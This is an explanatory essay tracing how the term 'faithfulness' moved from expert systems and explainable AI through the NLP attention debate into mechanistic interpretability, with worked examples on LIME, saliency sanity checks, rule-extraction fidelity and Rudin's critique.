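# How the term "faithfulness" moved from explainable AI into mechanistic interpretability

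## What it means to call an explanation faithful

Researchers agree that an explanation of an AI model is faithful when it is true to the model. Most models of interest are neural networks, which perform long chains of arithmetic on millions or billions of learned numbers. Nobody can tell just by reading those numbers why a network gave one answer and not another, so people who rely on an explanation can't check it simply by looking inside the model. Researchers disagree about whether a faithful explanation has to be true to the model's outputs, its reasoning, or the internal mechanism that produces the outputs.

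### Same outputs, different steps

An explanation can predict every output of a program correctly and still be false about how the program works. Insertion sort, for example, takes numbers one at a time and slides each into its place among those already in order. Merge sort puts neighbouring pairs in order, then merges the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on. Both turn 4, 2, 3, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 4, and they agree on every other list too, but only merge sort passes through 2, 4, 1, 3 on the way. Someone who has a merge-sort program and cannot see inside it could therefore be given a clear description of insertion sort as the explanation, and no output would show that it was wrong.

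An explanation has *output agreement* with a model if it reproduces the model's outputs or lets someone predict them. It has *mechanism agreement* if it describes the computation the model performs. If a merge-sort program is explained with a description of insertion sort, the explanation has perfect output agreement but lacks mechanism agreement, because the two algorithms produce the same sorted list through different steps.

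*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses sorting algorithms to illustrate how an explanation of a neural network can match the network's outputs without matching how it computes them. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, adds that if two sorting algorithms had to match in memory after every computational step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. So the more intermediate states an explanation has to get right, the less its mechanism can differ from the network's.

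The distinction has other names in print. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it *behavioural faithfulness* when the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, and *explanatory faithfulness* when the steps of the explanation match the model's internal mechanisms. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) formally defines explanatory faithfulness in terms of the intermediate values that an explanation gives for each layer of the network, over a stated distribution of data. This definition is close to Olah's condition on memory, but it covers only that distribution.

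Trained networks, like sorting algorithms, can reach the same answers by different methods. One example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2 when the numbers run to 12. Earlier work had found small networks that treat the numbers as angles on a dial and add the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that networks with a similar structure tend to use a different algorithm, which works from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the dial, and that they often run several imperfect copies of it in parallel. As the networks' width and the strength of their attention (the operation that moves information between positions in the input) varied, the algorithm they learned switched sharply from one to the other. A researcher who knew only the earlier result, and tested it only by checking the networks' sums, would have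 attributed the wrong algorithm to many of them.

Output agreement still has advantages. Anyone who can run the model can check it, and users of an explanation often want a prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases a test on prediction. An observer sees a language model's answer to a question, with or without the model's explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate.

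The two sorting procedures give the same output for every list, so someone who wanted only the sorted list would lose nothing by believing the wrong description. Researchers have no such guarantee with neural networks. They compare an explanation with a model on a sample of inputs, and two mechanisms that give the same outputs on that sample may differ on other inputs. This is one reason Olah cares about mechanism.

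Mechanism agreement is hard to judge because somebody has to say what the mechanism is, and a program can be accurately described in several ways. A run of merge sort is a series of merges, but it is also a series of comparisons between numbers and a series of instructions to a processor. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that neural networks likewise have mechanisms nested inside mechanisms, and that no single level is uniquely the real one. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* takes the firmer view that the network contains an explanation for researchers to extract (the model's "ur-explanation"), and concedes that explanatory faithfulness can't be defined without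 one. The sorting case suggests that this disagreement has limits, since somebody who accepts many levels of description can still say that insertion sort is the wrong account of a merge-sort program at any level that mentions the order of the steps.

### Plausibility

Faithfulness is separate from how convincing an explanation is to people, which is usually called *plausibility*. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, written for natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language. They described faithfulness as accuracy about the model's true reasoning process. The phrase "reasoning process" leaves open whether faithfulness concerns a model's outputs or its mechanism, and they asked what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare two of them.

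One of their examples is a system with an added text generator trained on human-written explanations. The generator learns to write the kind of justification people give for a decision, but nothing guarantees that its text is connected to how the model decided. They also imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

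An explanation can also be faithful without being persuasive. A printout of all the numbers in a network, with the rules for combining them, describes the computation exactly but would persuade nobody. Some researchers have wanted to define "explanation" so that only a faithful one counts. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, identify this requirement as a core part of a long NLP dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

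### The objects that researchers call faithful

Explanations of AI models take quite different forms, and the form affects what anyone can test.

A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a decision tree or a list of rules, that imitates a complicated one. The well-known tools LIME and SHAP fit a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near a particular input. Researchers can count how often a surrogate's predictions match the original model's, and the older term for that rate is *fidelity*.

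A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. For text, the scores are usually shown as a heat map over the words. A rationale is a span of the input text offered as the reason for a prediction. If a model rates a film review as negative, the rationale might be the words "I left after twenty minutes". Neither an attribution nor a rationale produces predictions, so researchers test them indirectly. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, describes one method in which researchers remove the rationale from the text and measure how far the model's confidence falls.

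A circuit is a subset of the model's own components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a particular task. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of induction heads, which help a language model continue the sequence ABABA with B. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text. Some of the heads in this example search for an earlier A, and others attend to whatever came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this covers only part of the path from input to output. A complete account would also include how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from the heads' output to B.

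Single neurons often make poor units for such an account because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. To address this problem, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the original network's activations (the values its components take on a given input) from a few active features at a time. They hope each feature will correspond to one thing a person can name. A transcoder is also a sparse network, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can stand in for that layer.

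Olah thinks that researchers, himself included, underestimated the importance of the move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder's features describe what the activations contain. They may be awkward for describing the model's computation, but he thinks they will not mislead anyone about it. A transcoder models the computation itself, and it can produce nearly the right outputs by a different method from the model's.

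### Ablation

To find out what a component does, researchers often ablate it, which means disabling it and seeing how the output changes. They run the model on an input, replace the component's activation, and let the rest of the computation continue from the altered value. The replacement may be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on another input. The choice matters because setting a component to zero when it is never near zero in normal use may disrupt later layers simply by giving them a value outside its usual range.

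Researchers can ablate one component to see whether the model needs it for a task, or ablate everything outside a circuit to see whether the circuit alone is enough. Circuit papers measure how much of the full model's behaviour remains after the second kind of ablation and call the result faithfulness. *Circuit score* is a less ambiguous name for this measure.

Both procedures use the model's behaviour to draw conclusions about its internals, as Williams and colleagues observe. They still give better evidence about mechanism than matching answers from an unmodified model can. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes an experiment with probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. Probes could recover parts of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model from Google. Yet when Elazar and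 colleagues removed the information that the probes relied on, BERT's performance at language modelling hardly changed, which suggests that the model made little use of it. The paper criticises researchers in the field for often implying that a model *has* a concept when they have shown only that a probe *predicts* a label.

The table applies the two kinds of agreement to each object.

| Explanation | Output agreement | Mechanism agreement |
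|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | It makes the same predictions as the model | Its rules are the ones that the model applies |
| Feature attribution | Removing high-scoring parts of the input changes the output as the scores imply | The scores match the part that each piece of input plays in the computation |
| Rationale | The model makes the same prediction from the rationale alone | The model based its prediction on those words when it had the whole text |
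| Circuit | The circuit keeps the model's behaviour when researchers ablate the rest | The circuit does the task in the intact model, by the steps that the researchers describe |
| Sparse autoencoder features | The model behaves the same with the rebuilt activations in place of its own | Later layers use those features as units |
| Transcoder | Its outputs match the layer's outputs | It computes them in the way that the layer does |

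### Three communities

Explainable AI studies how to make the decisions of all kinds of AI systems understandable to specialists and to the people they affect. NLP interpretability studies what language models have learned about language and why they produce their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse-engineer trained networks by finding the mechanisms by which they work. The borders between these fields are loose. For example, Williams and colleagues treat mechanistic interpretability as the branch of explainable AI that seeks to give theorists explanations of models that were not designed to be interpretable.

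According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the language-model branch of mechanistic interpretability developed alongside an NLP community that already had similar goals. NLP researchers were publishing analyses of neural models by 2016 and held their own first workshop, BlackBoxNLP, in 2018. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in work on computer vision, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which score the pixels of an image. Mechanistic interpretability researchers turned to language models in 2021, and the field attracted people from outside NLP, many of them worried that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 these newcomers shared most of their research on blogs, forums and chat servers. Many NLP researchers were unaware of it, and others complained in public that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods. More recently,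 NLP researchers have begun to call their own work mechanistic.

Saphra and Wiegreffe tell this history largely from the NLP side (Wiegreffe co-wrote one of the papers in the dispute over attention), although they thank Olah for discussing it with them. Their account makes it easy to see how a term could pass from one community to the other without the methods attached to it. But they are writing about the word "mechanistic", and the separation of the two groups does not by itself show that "faithfulness" moved in that way.

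Two related uses of the word raise different problems. An automatic summary is faithful if the source text supports its contents. A chain of thought, meaning the steps a model writes out before its answer, is faithful if it reflects the reasoning behind that answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) is a recent example of research on this second use.

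### Two disputed questions

The dispute over evidence is about whether preserving a model's output shows that researchers have found its mechanism. There is some reason to think it does, at least for circuits. A circuit, unlike a surrogate, consists of the model's own parts. If those parts can do the task with everything else disabled, they plausibly also do it in the intact model.

*How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to doubt that comparing inputs and outputs is enough to identify a single subcircuit. It describes a tiny network, with two hidden layers of two neurons each, that computes XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). An exhaustive search found several subcircuits, with different neurons, that gave the right answer on all four possible inputs. Testing the leading candidates on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training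 range did not single one out. In a second network, trained on data with almost no noise, one subcircuit was more robust to noise while another generalised better. The experiment did not test whether interventions inside the subcircuits would distinguish them, and a network this small can show only that the problem is possible.

The other dispute is over whether the rules that Jacovi and Goldberg attached to the word also apply to researchers who later used it for circuits and transcoders. One of those rules is that human judgements of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. It is unclear whether the rules carry over. One reason to say they do is that a reader who knows the NLP sense may assume that any claim of faithfulness follows them. On the other hand, a community may define its own terms, and a circuit paper that defines faithfulness as preserved behaviour,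 and then measures preserved behaviour, has tested the property it defined.

Both uses of the word are current. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an NLP thesis, keeps Jacovi and Goldberg's definition and warns that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, whose results may vary with the task and the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, asks whether attribution scores reflect the causal effects of a model's components, and answers with ablation and related interventions. The review also lists human interpretability as a separate dimension, so at least one of the older distinctions has a counterpart in mechanistic work, whether it came from NLP or arose independently.

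## Explainable AI: fidelity as agreement with the model's outputs

### Expert systems

Before neural networks became common, researchers wanted expert systems to explain their advice. An expert system is a program that applies facts and rules from specialists, such as "if the engine turns over but does not start, check the fuel supply". People can read such rules, so a program can build an explanation from them.

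Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, listed nine properties that an expert system's explainer should have, the first of which was fidelity. Citing papers by William Swartout from 1983 and 1990, they wrote that users can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. They therefore required the explainer to compose its text directly from the knowledge that the system uses to solve problems. They ruled out text written in advance by a programmer, because an expert system keeps changing and nobody can be sure that the old text still describes what the program does.

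One of their examples is an adviser for Lisp programmers that recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF. To justify the advice, the explainer looks up the differences between the two commands in the adviser's own knowledge base and selects the one that affects how easy a program is to maintain. It tells the user that SETQ can assign a value only to a simple variable, while SETF can assign one to any "generalized variable". If its record of the user suggests that this term is new to them, it adds a definition. Correcting the knowledge base's entry for SETF would also correct future explanations.

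Fidelity in this sense concerns process, so it is close to mechanism agreement. Moore and Paris proposed no score for it because the design was supposed to guarantee it. However, drawing text from the system's knowledge base ensures only that the system holds the stated facts, not that those facts led to a particular recommendation. To establish that, the explainer also needs a record of what the program did, and Moore and Paris included an execution history among the sources it should use. They listed naturalness, which meant following the patterns of human explanation, as a separate requirement. Almost thirty years later, Jacovi and Goldberg drew a similar distinction between faithfulness and plausibility.

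### Rule extraction

A trained neural network has no rules that a person can read. In the 1990s, researchers tried to extract rules from networks after training. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle surveyed these techniques in 1995. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik published TREPAN, which runs a network on many examples and builds a decision tree that imitates its outputs. A decision tree is a series of questions about the input, such as "Is the applicant's income above £30,000?", that ends in a prediction.

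Rule-extraction researchers measured fidelity as the share of inputs on which the extracted rules and the network give the same answer. Jacovi and Goldberg still define it that way for decision trees and rule lists, as accuracy with the model's decisions taken as the right answers. The rule-extraction researchers may have taken the word from work on expert systems or chosen it independently, but they used it more narrowly than that work did. They had good reason to, since nobody knew how to compare the steps of a tree with the steps of a network, while matching answers were easy to count.

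Rules can have high fidelity and still make many wrong predictions. Suppose a bank's network correctly predicts whether 600 of 1,000 past borrowers repaid their loans. A researcher trains a decision tree to imitate the network, and the two agree on 950 borrowers. Of the other 50, the network is correct for 30 and the tree for 20, so the tree is correct for 590 borrowers in all. Its fidelity is 95%, but its accuracy is 59% because it repeats most of the network's mistakes.

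Suppose the researcher trains a second tree on the borrowers' actual repayment records. This tree is right about 800 borrowers but agrees with the network on only 600. The bank would make better lending decisions with the second tree. But someone who wants to predict the network's outputs should use the first tree, because an explanation of a model should reproduce the model's mistakes.

Fidelity can also be high simply because the model gives the same answer most of the time. If a network approves 95% of applicants, a decision tree that asks no questions and approves everybody has 95% fidelity. But it disagrees with the network on every refusal, and refused applicants are the most likely to ask for an explanation. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on and how often the model gives each answer.

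Even 100% fidelity means only that the outputs agree. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers who treat it as evidence about a model's reasoning assume that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. The two sorting programs in the previous section show that this assumption can fail.

### LIME

A decision tree small enough to read may be unable to match a complicated classifier on every input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which imitates the classifier only near the input whose prediction is being explained. LIME is "model-agnostic" because it uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works with any classifier. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), the same researchers argued that a local imitation may be feasible where a global one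 is not.

Take a classifier that judges a product review to be positive. LIME represents the review as a list of the words it contains. It deletes words at random to make thousands of variants and runs the classifier on each one. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one that gives a weight to each word and adds up the weights of the words present. The explanation is a short list of words with their weights. The formal objective is:

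ξ(x) = arg min over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the review, f is the classifier, G is the set of simple models that LIME may choose from, and ξ(x) is the one it chooses. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any model with more than K words and zero otherwise, so it acts as a limit on the length of the list. The term L measures how "unfaithful", in their word, the simple model is to the classifier near x:

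L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is one of the variants, and z′ is the list of words left in it. LIME squares the difference between the classifier's output and the simple model's, then multiplies it by a weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the original review and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A variant at a distance of σ/2 gets a weight of about 0.78, and one at 2σ gets about 0.02. An error of 0.1 on the nearer variant therefore adds more to the total than an error of 0.5 on the farther one. To find an approximate solution, LIME selects K words with a standard statistical procedure and then fits their weights in the simple model.

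Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" if it matches the model's behavior near the input. Suppose an explanation gives "excellent" a large positive weight. If the explanation is locally faithful, removing the word from this review, or from a very similar one, would usually lower the classifier's output. This may not hold for other reviews, where the word may not matter. Local faithfulness, which Ribeiro and colleagues also call "local fidelity", is thus agreement with the classifier's outputs over a small weighted region, and it does not show how the classifier arrives at those outputs.

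One of their experiments, however, tested something closer to mechanism. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regression and decision tree classifiers on reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each classifier to ten words per review. People can inspect both kinds of classifier, so the researchers knew which words each one had used. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on both sets of reviews, and the researchers concluded that the explanations were faithful to the models. So the paper that did much to popularise the term in machine learning already used it in two ways, for matching a model's outputs on similar inputs and for identifying the inputs the model relies on.

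The result is good evidence about those classifiers, but it may not carry over to neural networks. Logistic regression adds up weighted words, as LIME's own explanations do, and both kinds of classifier used few words. Nobody has a list of the inputs a large network really used, which is why people want an explanation. The 90% figure also measures recall, so an explanation can include words the classifier ignored without lowering its score.

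Ribeiro and colleagues described some limits of their method. If a classifier calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image regions will explain why, because the tone covers the whole picture. If a model's output changes in a complicated way even near the input being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the variants and showing the user the result.

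### Testing feature attributions

Researchers can compare the predictions of LIME's simple model with those of the classifier it explains. A saliency map only scores the pixels of an image, so it contains no predictions to compare.

Perturbation tests deal with this by treating the scores as predictions of what would happen if part of the image changed. A researcher covers or scrambles the highest-scoring regions first and records how fast the classifier's confidence falls. Suppose a network labels a photograph "heron" with 95% confidence. If covering the top tenth of the pixels reduces this to 30%, while covering a random tenth reduces it only to 85%, then the map has identified regions that the output depends on. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) credits such tests to two 2017 papers by Samek, Montavon and others. NLP researchers run similar tests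 by erasing words from a text.

Perturbation tests share a difficulty with ablation. A photograph with grey squares on it may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the heron's beak is missing. A map might also score well on these tests without depending on the model at all. Photographs usually have sharp outlines where the objects are, and many classifiers use those outlines. A program that only traces outlines could therefore mark regions whose removal hurts the classifier, without access to the classifier.

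Adebayo and colleagues suspected that some popular saliency methods worked rather like this. They noticed that the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. They devised two checks.

The first check randomises the model's parameters, the numbers it has learned. The researchers made a map for a trained network, replaced the parameters with random values, and made the map again. If a method depends on what the network has learned, the two maps should be very different. In one version, they started by randomising the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the input, adding one layer at each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. At each step they compared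 the new map with the original using several measures of similarity, including whether the pixels ranked in the same order in both.

For the second check, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new pictures, it did no better than chance. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of medical scans: if the explanation of a scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

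Two methods passed, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. The gradient measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and Grad-CAM makes a coarser map from one of the network's later layers. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Guided Backpropagation works like the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM.

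Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients and a simpler method multiply gradients by the input image. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised many layers. The pixels also stayed in roughly the same order of importance if one ignores the signs of their scores, but with the signs included, the similarity fell to zero almost at once. The outline remains visible because of the multiplication. In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, the background is all zeros, so the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, and the map has the digit's shape whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging by eye could mistake such a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation.

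They also explained why edges appear in these maps by analysing a single-layer network that passes one small filter over the image and ignores negative results. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter results are positive. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform patch of the image and changes at an edge, so edges show up even if the filter is untrained. They suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

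These checks are mainly useful for ruling out unfaithful methods. Adebayo and colleagues say that methods that fail are unsuitable for tasks that need explanations faithful to the model or the data-generating process. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method is faithful. For example, a program that used the network's parameters to seed a random pattern of dots would explain nothing, but it would pass the first check because new parameters would produce new dots.

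*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the parameter check to an image classifier called HiT and finds little similarity between the maps before and after the parameters are randomised. This result supports only the conclusion that the maps depend on the parameters, but the paper takes it to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the parameter check depends on the images used. In its experiments, each picture contained two objects, and one network was trained to name the first and another to name the second, so a good map had to mark a different object for each network. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, and these checks gave no reason to prefer one to the other. This doesn't show that Guided Backpropagation is reliable on ordinary photographs, where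 its maps hardly changed, but it suggests that part of the original result came from using pictures with only one obvious thing to mark.

The checks still caught a problem that other tests had missed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of these methods, reports that some methods found to be independent of the model had done very well on other measures of quality. Unlike a fidelity score, the parameter check also requires changing the inside of the model, but it can only show that an explanation depends on the parameters, not that it describes what they do. Researchers have since run randomisation checks on sparse autoencoders too.

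### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against explaining black boxes in this way when the stakes are high, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model and make it unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and she argues that a user who can't tell which cases those are can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

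Part of this argument depends on treating faithfulness as completeness. A statement much shorter than the network, such as "The network ignores the applicant's postcode", may still be exactly true of a network with a billion parameters. The 10% disagreement is also less hidden than it sounds, because a user who has both sets of predictions can see whether they match in a given case.

Rudin's second argument applies even if the explanation makes no errors. An explanation can give nearly the same predictions as the model while using completely different features. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but do not use race directly. In the data Rudin has worked with, however, both features are correlated with race. A rule that mentioned race could therefore imitate such a model fairly well, but it would mislead a judge or defendant about what the model does.

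Rudin thinks this may have happened with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. Because COMPAS is secret, she claims only that this is possible. Even a high fidelity score would not settle the matter, because ProPublica's charge was about the inputs COMPAS uses, and a model fitted to its scores is evidence only about its outputs.

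People who defend approximate explanations can accept most of this. Ribeiro and colleagues had already said that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that an explanation loses information, and they want researchers to work out when one is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful. Rudin says that many of these methods produce useful summaries of a model's predictions, but she would prefer people to call them summaries or trends rather than explanations.

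Ribeiro and colleagues also give some evidence that LIME's explanations are useful. They trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. On new web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. Crowd workers with no background in machine learning then read the explanations and marked words the classifier should not use, and retraining without those words improved its accuracy on the new pages.

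In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies by giving it wolf pictures that all had snow in the background. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

In the first of these cases, people treated the explanation as a hypothesis about what was wrong and tested it by retraining the classifier. An approximate explanation is good enough for that, because a wrong guess wastes only a little time. The judge in Rudin's example has no such test and has to accept the explanation as given. Rudin's objection is therefore strongest where the user can't check an explanation before acting on it, and her paper is about such decisions.

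For such decisions, Rudin recommends models that people can understand without a separate explanation. One of her examples predicts rearrest from three rules about age and past crimes, and she reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Her recommendation returns to Moore and Paris's remedy, in which the explanation comes from the same rules that make the decision. She concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where deep networks have a large advantage, but she thinks researchers can build some forms of it into those networks too. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the claim that a model is interpretable must itself be tested.

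### A mistaken origin

Jacovi and Goldberg give the wrong origin for the term "faithful interpretability". They write in a footnote that, to their knowledge, it was coined in "Harrington et al. (1985)" and reinforced by Ribeiro and colleagues. Their paper has been influential. For example, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) adopts their definition of a faithful explanation.

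The 1985 work is *Harvey Friedman's Research on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a volume about the mathematical logician, edited by Leo Harrington and three colleagues. Its chapter titles include "Intuitionistic Set Theory" and "Some Rapidly Growing Functions", and none of them concerns explaining AI systems.

Logicians use "faithful interpretation" for a relation between formal theories, where a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. An interpretation of theory T in theory S gives each sentence in T's language a counterpart in S's language, and whenever T proves a sentence, S must prove its counterpart. The interpretation is faithful if the reverse also holds, so that S proves the counterpart only when T proves the original sentence.

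The axioms of the theory of partial orders describe relations like "is the same person as, or an ancestor of". A logician can interpret the theory in arithmetic by translating the relation as "is less than or equal to", because arithmetic proves that numbers satisfy all the axioms. This interpretation is not faithful, because arithmetic also proves that, of any two numbers, one is less than or equal to the other, and the corresponding sentence does not follow from the axioms for partial orders. For example, two people can be cousins without either being the other's ancestor.

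Friedman did prove a theorem about this. *The Small-Is-Very-Small Principle* (2018), a logic paper by Albert Visser, says roughly that if a consistent theory has finitely many axioms, can handle finite sequences of its own objects, and interprets another theory whose theorems a computer could list, then it also interprets that theory faithfully. Visser cites a 1985 discussion of the theorem, probably Craig Smoryński's chapter on nonstandard models in the Harrington volume. The book that Jacovi and Goldberg cite may therefore contain both "faithful" and "interpretability", but in an unrelated sense.

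Logicians had also used the phrase before 1985. Solomon Feferman, Georg Kreisel and Steven Orey published the paper *1-Consistency and Faithful Interpretations*, which a bibliographic record dates to 1962 and Feferman's own list of publications to 1960.

Nobody has shown that AI researchers got the term from logicians. The requirement that Moore and Paris called fidelity also has an earlier source within AI, as the first paper they cite for it is Swartout's from 1983. "Faithful" is an ordinary English word for describing a good copy or translation, so researchers in the two fields could easily have chosen it independently.

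## Natural language processing: faithfulness as accuracy about the reasoning process

In 2019, NLP researchers began to argue about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, and it became clear that they disagreed about what an explanation had to do. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg proposed their definition of faithfulness, with rules for testing it.

### The attention dispute

In the models they argued about, a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention layer gives each hidden state a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The model makes its prediction from the weighted average:

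ŷ = σ(θ · Σ αₜhₜ)

Here hₜ is the hidden state for word t, αₜ is its attention weight, θ is a set of learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability. Researchers often shaded the words with the highest weights and presented them as the reason for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice by asking whether attention weights are faithful explanations, meaning that they indicate why a model made its prediction. They reasoned that if so, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should produce different predictions. They trained models to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and medical records, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

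To check for agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, computed for words instead of pixels. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For a set of long film reviews, τ averaged 0.37. It averaged about 0.30 when they compared the attention ranking with a ranking by how much deleting each word changed the output. The gradient and deletion rankings usually agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

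The agreement between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately. They suspected that agreement was lower with the recurrent network because its hidden state for each word also contains information from the surrounding words. In "what a waste of time", for example, a high weight on the hidden state for "waste" does not mean that the word "waste" was important.

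One negative review in their data contained that phrase. The model gave a high weight to "waste" and put the probability that the review was positive at 0.01. Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed it by only 0.006. They then searched for alternatives like this across all their datasets. In simplified form, they looked for weights α̃ that

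maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to TVD(ŷ(α̃), ŷ(α)) ≤ ε

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of attention weights are and cannot exceed about 0.69. The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. For classification, Jain and Wallace set ε, the limit on TVD, to 0.01 and often found weights whose JSD from the originals was close to the maximum. Medical records of patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words strongly indicate the disease and moving the weights away from those words changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention layers do not provide meaningful explanations.

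Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the results on agreement convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the attention layer from the parameters that normally compute its weights, then chosen new weights separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a trained model would produce those weights. The long film reviews average 179 words, and with about 179 weights to adjust and only one output to hold steady, it is unsurprising that many settings work.

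They therefore trained a complete second model to copy the first one's predictions while giving different attention weights. Its training minimised

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the new model, b is the original, KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and λ sets how much that difference counts. Such models do exist. On the long film reviews, one matched the original's accuracy, and its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average, although its weights were at an average JSD of 0.405 from the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as some support for the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they thought the earlier experiment had greatly exaggerated the effect.

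In another test, they gave every word equal weight, and models that sort news articles by topic did almost as well as before (0.960 instead of 0.964 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1). They dropped those datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also retrained the models from eight random starting points and found that this alone made the attention weights for patients without diabetes vary a good deal.

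Finally, they passed the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the long film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the model trained to differ. The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. But this is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the words that help a second network may not be the ones the first network used.

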